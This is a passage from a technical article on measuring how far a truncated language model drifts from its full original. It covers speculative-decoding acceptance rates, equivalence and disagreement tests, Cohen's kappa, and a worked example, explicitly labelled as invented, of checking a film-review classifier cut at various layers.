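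The truncated model's lower confidence explains much of the difference. Removing ten layers lowered the average probability of Laya's top option from 92% to 26%, but the same option usually still ranked first. Removing the top layers shrank nearly all the margins, whereas random noise raises some and lowers others. With six layers removed, fitting a temperature reduced the calibration error from 39.2% to 3.6%, which suggests that truncation had changed only the scale of the scores, not the order of the options.

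Total variation is a poor substitute for counting the answers that change when a model is truncated. But researchers can still use it to detect changes in confidence, which may alter explanations based on confidence, such as LIME's, even if every answer stays the same.

Small margins in the full model can indicate which answers are at risk of changing. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, six kinds of compression changed an average of 23.4% of decisions on the 20% of examples where the full model was least confident, and 2.6% on the 20% where it was most confident. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026), a study of image classifiers converted to 8-bit form, found that margins predicted which answers would change only when the conversion preserved accuracy. In badly damaged models, even answers with large margins changed. A researcher who checks only small-margin answers could therefore miss most of the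 disagreements in a model that has lost too many layers.

### Draft acceptance as a measure of agreement

Speculative decoding, a method for speeding up text generation, produces a measure of agreement as a by-product. A faster draft model proposes several tokens, and the full model, called the target, checks them in a single pass. The target keeps the proposals before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own token. The draft model then continues from there.

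If the target always chooses its top token, it accepts a proposal exactly when the draft has the same top token. The acceptance rate for the first proposed token is then 1 minus the disagreement rate. If both models sample at random from their probabilities, the target accepts a token with probability p / q, or always if p is at least as large as q. The draft proposes the token with probability q, so the chance that it is both proposed and accepted is the smaller of p and q. Adding these up gives:

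acceptance rate = Σ min(p, q) = 1 − total variation

In the Mary and John example, this is 0.44 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.84. Under the first rule, the target would reject the draft's top choice, "John", outright. Because the two acceptance rates measure different things, a report should state which rule it used.

Some speculative decoding systems use a truncated model as the draft model. *HiSpec* (2025) describes self-speculative decoding as drafting tokens from a shallow layer and checking them with the final one. In *Pipeline Parallelism is All You Need for Optimized Early-Exit Based Self-Speculative Decoding* (2025), the draft model consists of the full model's first E layers, a normalisation and a linear readout. Checking reuses the draft model's activations, so only the remaining layers have to run. In that study, the full model rejected most of the draft tokens at each step.

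One rejection discards all the proposals after it, so a target model can reject most of a draft model's tokens even if the two agree at most positions. Suppose a draft model agrees with its target at 80% of positions, independently, and proposes five tokens at a time. The target will keep 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁵ = 2.7 of them on average, or 54%. If the same model proposed one token at a time, its acceptance rate would be 80%. Acceptance rates are therefore comparable only between models that propose the same number of tokens at a time, and they are easiest to interpret when that number is one.

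*Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports that a separate 1-billion-parameter model had an average per-token acceptance rate of 54% with a 7-billion-parameter target, ranging from 52% on mathematics to 57% on chat. A truncated model with a similar rate under the same conditions would be no closer to its original than this separate, much smaller model is to its target.

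Which interior layers the draft skips can make a large difference. *ConfLayers* (2026) searched for layers that LLaMA-2-13B could skip on GSM8K, starting with layers skipped at regular intervals. The target accepted an average of 1.42 tokens in a row with the set found in the first round, and 9.13 with the set found seven rounds later. The search used text that the model was generating at the time, so the best set for one kind of text may not be the best for another.

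A researcher can estimate acceptance without building a speculative decoding system. *Super Apriel* (2026) notes that text generated once by the target is enough to test many drafts. For truncation, a researcher can store the full model's responses and score them at every possible cut. Felicio tested such estimates in a working system with smaller and quantized draft models. Total variation on stored text predicted acceptance with an average error of 1.1% to 2.4%. Felicio did not test truncated drafts, and the Laya results suggest that measured disagreement would be a safer basis for predicting top-token acceptance.

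The acceptance rate can still make a truncated model look closer to the original than it would be when generating text on its own. The original model corrects the truncated one after each rejection, so an early mistake doesn't affect later tokens. Averaging over all tokens also gives most of the weight to easy ones. If one token in a 50-token response states the verdict, the truncated model could match the other 49, reach 98% agreement and still get the verdict wrong every time. A researcher studying the verdict should measure agreement at that token.

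## How to check a truncated model for drift

A compressed model can get different items right from its original even when their benchmark accuracy, the usual evidence that they match, is almost the same. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 paired evaluations from public records, each comparing a compressed model with its original on one task. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points, but the median correctness churn, the share of items that only one of the two models got right, was 12.0%. In 145 of the evaluations, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different items right.

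The study covers compression in general and its data come mostly from quantized models, so 12% is not an estimate for truncation. The data also depend on which models people submitted to a public leaderboard and which results one vendor released.

Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. The developers never declared a tolerance in advance or released the item-by-item results a reader would need to check their claims. Only 11 of the claims came with enough detail to assess, and Singh estimated that 10 of those used evaluations large enough to test for a tolerance of 2 percentage points.

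### Why finding no difference is not enough

A small test set will rarely produce a significant difference in accuracy between the truncated and full models, even when the models differ greatly, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that they are equivalent.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compares a compressed model with the original using a version of McNemar's test, which counts only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the two models are equally accurate, these items should split about evenly between them, so a lopsided split is evidence of damage. The test detected a drop in accuracy of 0.3 percentage points on about 20,000 items, but an even split doesn't show that the models are equivalent. Removing eight layers from the encoder Laya changed about a quarter of its 800 answers, but it gained nearly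 as many correct answers as it lost, so McNemar's test would give no sign of harm.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim of equivalence, as *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) explains. The researcher declares a tolerance m and runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a fall in accuracy of m or more and the other to rule out a rise of m or more. If both succeed, the researcher can conclude that accuracy changed by less than m.

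Running two tests, each at the 5% level, does not raise the risk of a false conclusion above 5%. If the true change is larger than m, one of the tests should fail, and the chance that it passes anyway is at most 5%, so the chance that both pass is also at most 5%. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives this argument in general form. In practice, the researcher can compute a 90% confidence interval for the change and check that it lies entirely between −m and +m. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) uses this rule to compare two kinds of probe, with a tolerance of 0.03.

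For Laya, accuracy changed by +0.5 percentage points, with a 90% interval from about −1.7 to +2.7. With a tolerance of 2 points, the 800 questions therefore show neither damage nor equivalence. Such inconclusive results are usual, making up 69% of the evaluations of community-made models in Singh's data and 78% of those of the vendor's models.

### How many examples an equivalence test needs

Singh calculates the number of items from the churn d and the tolerance m, both written as fractions:

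n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

The number 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.842 to an 80% chance that the test succeeds. With 12% churn and a tolerance of 2 points, the formula gives 6.183 × 0.12 / 0.0004, or 1,855 items. With 20% churn and a tolerance of 3 points, it gives 1,374. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of items needed.

Singh's formula for the number of test items needed doesn't include the benchmark's difficulty. At typical levels of churn and a tolerance of 2 points, it gives 2,164 items for MMLU and 749 for GPQA, a harder set of science questions, because compression changed fewer answers on GPQA.

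These numbers are optimistic for two reasons. First, they hold only if the true change in accuracy is zero. If it were 1 point and the tolerance 2, the margin would be only 1 point, and the requirement would rise from 1,855 to about 7,420. Second, the formula gives each test an 80% chance of success, although Singh describes this as the chance for the whole procedure. The two tests fail on different occasions, each 20% of the time, so both succeed only 60% of the time. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 gives an 80% chance that both succeed and raises the two requirements to about 2,570 and 1,904.

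### A bound on disagreement

Passing an equivalence test shows that two models have similar accuracy, but not that they give the same answers. Singh compared two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K and found accuracies 0.58 percentage points apart. Yet on 17.7% of the items, one version was right and the other was wrong, and the answers differed on 28.7%. The disagreement rate therefore needs its own upper bound.

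If two models agree on all n examples in a random sample, the highest disagreement rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 / n

If the truncated and full models agree on all 300 examples, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 1%. If they disagree on three, it could be as high as about 2.6%. These upper bounds are the rates at which a sample of 300 would contain so few disagreements only 5% of the time, and standard statistical software can calculate them.

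This calculation doesn't require labels, so a researcher can use any text of the right kind. It can also make the equivalence test unnecessary, because accuracy cannot change by more than the share of answers that change. If the two models differ on fewer than 2% of answers, their accuracies are within 2 points of each other.

### A procedure in seven steps

A fuller check combines published methods with some steps inferred from them. The following example and its results are invented. A 32-layer model labels film reviews "positive" or "negative", and a researcher wants to know which sentences and attention heads determine the label. To save computation, the researcher hopes to use only the first layers, with the original readout.

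| Step | Basis | Runs of the full model in the invented task |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the behaviour and the tolerance | Published for compressed models | None |
| 2. Run both models on the same prompts | Published for compressed models | 4,000 |
| 3. Break disagreement down by class and answer margin | Inferred from studies of which answers change | None |
| 4. Correct for chance agreement | Published for pairs of classifiers | None |
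| 5. Choose the cut on one set of prompts and test it on another | Published for early-exit models, adapted here to a fixed cut | 6,000 |
| 6. Make minimal edits to the inputs | Inferred from tests that use correct labels | 600 |
| 7. Repeat some interventions on the full model | Inferred from work on self-repair and attribution | 3,000 |

### Setting up the comparison

In the invented task, the behaviour is the choice between two labels at the last token of a fixed prompt. The inputs are English film reviews of about ten sentences. The researcher will accept less than 3% disagreement overall and less than 10% among the reviews that the full model labels negative. The negative reviews need their own limit because the full model labels only one review in ten negative, so a model that labelled every review positive would disagree with it on only 10% of reviews.

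Researchers need a reason for the tolerance they choose. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* allows a difference of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale because that is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores and less than the typical disagreement between human annotators. For a truncated model, the tolerance should be small compared with the set of answers the researcher wants to explain. If the full model mislabels 4% of reviews and the study is about those mistakes, disagreement on 3% of reviews could include most of them. Declaring the tolerance early is easy and prevents the researcher from choosing one that fits the results, but it doesn't make a badly chosen tolerance meaningful.

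The full and truncated models should be compared using the same prompts, numerical precision and scoring rule. In one of Singh's experiments, changing only the rule for extracting answers from the same outputs raised a model's GSM8K accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%.

Running the full model twice shows how much disagreement comes from numerical noise. When Kübler and colleagues repeated an evaluation of Llama-3.1 8B with the same command, 1.3% of the items switched between right and wrong. Changing the software or hardware raised this to 2.4–2.8%. These benchmarks included long generated answers, so a one-token label should vary less. In the invented task, two runs of the full model disagree on 2 of 2,000 reviews. If the noise had exceeded the tolerance, even the full model would have failed the check.

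The first run can also store the residual vector at the answer position after every layer, which lets the researcher calculate the answer at every possible cut. For a model as wide as Llama-3-8B, these vectors take up about 260 kilobytes per review at two bytes per number. The comparison can reveal disagreement only on the kinds of prompts it includes.

### Where the disagreements fall

The researcher starts with a cut after layer 20 and compares the labels on 2,000 reviews:

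| | Truncated model: positive | Truncated model: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model: positive | 1,780 | 20 | 1,800 |
| Full model: negative | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 1,880 | 120 | 2,000 |

The models agree on 94% of the reviews, but the truncated model changes half of the full model's negative labels. It has drifted towards the more common answer. Wang and Bagci saw the same tendency in the yes-or-no answers of the models they damaged. Counting disagreements separately for each class reveals this kind of drift, which the overall disagreement rate hides, without running the models again.

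The researcher also sorts the reviews by the full model's answer margin. The 400 reviews with the smallest margins contain 92 of the 120 disagreements, a rate of 23%, while the 1,200 with the largest margins contain 8. This pattern suggests the missing layers matter mainly in close cases. If many large-margin answers had changed, that would suggest the truncated model lacks something more basic. If correct labels are available, the full model's mistakes are worth reporting in a separate row, because later layers sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

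Kübler and colleagues suggest a way to find disagreements with fewer runs. They ran Llama-3.1 8B ten times on 12,032 difficult multiple-choice questions, with some randomness in its answers, and found 5,604 questions that it always got right or always got wrong. The remaining questions included 86% of the correctness changes in one compressed version of the model and 89% in another. A researcher can use the remaining questions to look for problems, but a disagreement rate estimated from them would be too high because the stable questions are missing.

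Some agreement would occur even between unrelated models. Two independent models that each say "yes" 90% of the time will both say "yes" on 81% of questions and both say "no" on 1%, so they agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement a pair of models has filled:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The full model calls 90% of the reviews positive and the truncated model 94%, so chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.94 + 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.852. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.852) / 0.148 = 0.59, which looks much weaker than the raw agreement of 94%.

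*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa as the share of questions on which one model copies the other's answer, assuming it answers the rest at random with the same overall frequencies. This interpretation is only approximate when the two models use the labels at different rates, as they do here.

Researchers can apply kappa to the models' answers or to whether each answer is right. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) applies it to whether answers are right, to compare the errors of image classifiers with those of people. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, object that this counts two different wrong answers as agreement, and they instead compare the probabilities that the models give to every option. For truncated models, kappa on the answers is probably better, because truncation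 often lowers confidence, which would lower a probability-based score even if every answer stayed the same.

Kappa is unreliable when nearly all the answers are the same, and it is undefined (0 / 0) when both models give every item the same single label. It is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items. They estimate the interval by resampling the items with replacement and recalculating kappa many times. Researchers should report the disagreement rate alongside kappa, since readers cannot tell from kappa alone how many answers changed.

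### Choosing the cut

With the vectors already stored, the researcher can compare several cuts on the same 2,000 reviews:

| Layers kept | Disagreement, all reviews | Disagreement, full model says negative | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.3% | 90% | 0.16 |
| 20 | 6.0% | 50% | 0.59 |
| 24 | 2.6% | 15% | 0.85 |
| 26 | 1.3% | 6% | 0.93 |
| 28 | 0.7% | 3% | 0.96 |

Keeping 24 layers meets the overall limit but not the one for negative reviews. Keeping 26 meets both, but the researcher chose that number based on the results, so they have to test it on new reviews.

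Work on early-exit models provides a precedent. In *Fast yet Safe*, Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024) define a "consistency risk", which measures an early answer's error against the full model's answer instead of the correct label. For top answers, this is the rate at which the two disagree. They use a calibration set, separate from the test data, to choose how confident the model must be before it exits early. A threshold that only just meets the tolerance on the calibration set can fail on new data if that set was unrepresentative, so their stricter method requires an upper confidence bound on the risk to meet the tolerance. *Consistent Accelerated Inference via Confident Adaptive Transformers* (2021) similarly limits how often an early answer may differ from the full model's.

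Other guarantees for early exit don't serve this purpose. The guarantee in *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (2026) is about how often a set of possible labels contains the correct one, and the paper notes that this does not cover agreement with the full-depth prediction.

Early-exit methods need special machinery because the stopping layer varies with the input. With one fixed cut, the ordinary upper bound on a disagreement rate should be enough. The researcher runs the full model on 6,000 new reviews and compares its answers with those at layer 26:

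| Reviews | Disagreements | Rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 6,000 | 96 | 1.6% | 1.9% | 3% |
| 600 that the full model calls negative | 42 | 7.0% | 9.0% | 10% |

The truncated model passes both tests. The researcher used 6,000 reviews because negative ones are rare. With 2,000 reviews, only about 200 would have been negative, and the same 7% rate would have had an upper bound of almost 11%. Because the model must pass both tests, the overall risk of a false pass stays at 5%, as with two one-sided tests, and neither test needs a stricter confidence level. If the model had failed, however, testing another cut on the same reviews would have added another chance of passing by luck.

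The result applies only to reviews from the same source. It may not hold for restaurant reviews or altered film reviews.

### Testing minimal edits

The next check uses edited inputs, because ordinary test sets may contain few examples near the decision boundary. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts edit test examples from ten datasets, including film reviews. The edits were small but usually changed the correct answer. Models scored up to 25% lower on the edited examples than on the originals.

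Gardner and colleagues compare a model's answers with the correct labels. To check a truncated model, a researcher can instead compare its answers with the full model's and see whether the same input edits change both models' answers. This use of their method is an inference.

*perturber* (2026) reports that a typo or a doubled space can turn a model's right answer to a multiple-choice question into a wrong one. Each edit that changes the meaning therefore needs to be paired with one that preserves it, to show how easily the models change their answers when the meaning stays the same.

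In the invented task, the researcher takes 300 reviews on which the models agree and prepares two versions of each. One replaces a single phrase, such as "I left smiling" with "I left early", and the other contains a typo. The models respond to the replaced phrases as follows:

| | Truncated model changes its answer | Truncated model keeps its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full model changes its answer | 225 | 15 |
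| Full model keeps its answer | 3 | 57 |

The two models respond differently to 18 of the 300 edits, or 6%, with an upper bound of 8.8%. That is within the 10% limit the researcher set in advance for edits. The typos change the full model's answer three times and the truncated model's four times, so random sensitivity to small changes explains little of the difference.

The 15 edits that affect only the full model are still worth examining. If most of them are in the last sentence of a review, the missing layers probably give extra weight to endings, and the truncated model will understate how much endings matter.

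A researcher who keeps only edits that change the truncated model's answer will miss those that affect only the full model. Gardner and colleagues recommend writing the edits without looking at model outputs, so that the examples don't reflect the quirks of one model.

They report that about a person-week of work can produce roughly 1,000 edited examples for many datasets. At that rate, replacing the 300 phrases would take a day or two, so this may be the step that takes the most human time. They also warn that such tests can show that a boundary is misplaced but not that it is correct, since nobody can write every possible edit.

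### Repeating the interventions

To test what happens when the model's internals are changed, a researcher has to repeat some of the planned experiments on the full model, because editing the input doesn't test this. No published protocol specifies how many to repeat. The reasons for repeating them are self-repair and the fact that agreement on answers is a poor guide to agreement on attributions.

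In the invented task, the researcher deletes each sentence in turn from 100 random reviews. In 93 of the reviews, the most influential sentence is the same for the full and truncated models. The size of its effect on the answer margin may still differ between the two, so a study of effect sizes would also need to compare the margins.

The researcher picks the ten attention heads with the largest effects in the truncated model and ten at random from the rest, then disables each one on 100 reviews. The random heads are included to catch any that affect the output only through the missing layers.

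Seven of the ten strong heads have similar effects in the full model. Disabling any one of the other three lowers the margin less than half as much in the full model as in the truncated one, probably because later layers compensate. One of the ten random heads has almost no effect in the truncated model but a large effect in the full one. The first 26 layers have 832 heads, and a random sample of ten is too small to show how many others behave this way. There could be only a few or more than 300.

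The researcher can therefore use the truncated model to find the most influential sentences, but should run the head experiments on the full model. Judging the truncated model only as a whole would have hidden this difference.

### When the full model is simpler

The checks in the invented task take 13,600 runs of the full model. The 26-layer version skips 6 of the 32 layers, which saves about 19% of the layer computation per run, so it would have to replace about 73,000 full-model runs before it saved any computation overall. Deleting each sentence in turn from 5,000 ten-sentence reviews takes only 50,000 runs, so the researcher would do better to use the full model throughout. If a cut at layer 8 passed the same checks, it would save 75% per run and make up for the checks after about 18,000 runs.

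A researcher whose machine lacks the memory for the full model may be able to borrow a larger one for a day, run the checks there, and do the main study on the smaller machine. Without any access to the full model, the researcher can't carry out most of the procedure, and conclusions about the full model's answers remain untested.

The full model is also the simpler choice for studying rare mistakes. Suppose it makes a certain kind of error on one review in a thousand. Even if the two models disagreed on at most 0.1% of reviews overall, the truncated model could differ on every review with that error, and the researcher would need about 3,000 examples with no disagreements to establish that limit.

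Studies of activations at or below the cut need none of these checks, since truncation leaves those activations unchanged.
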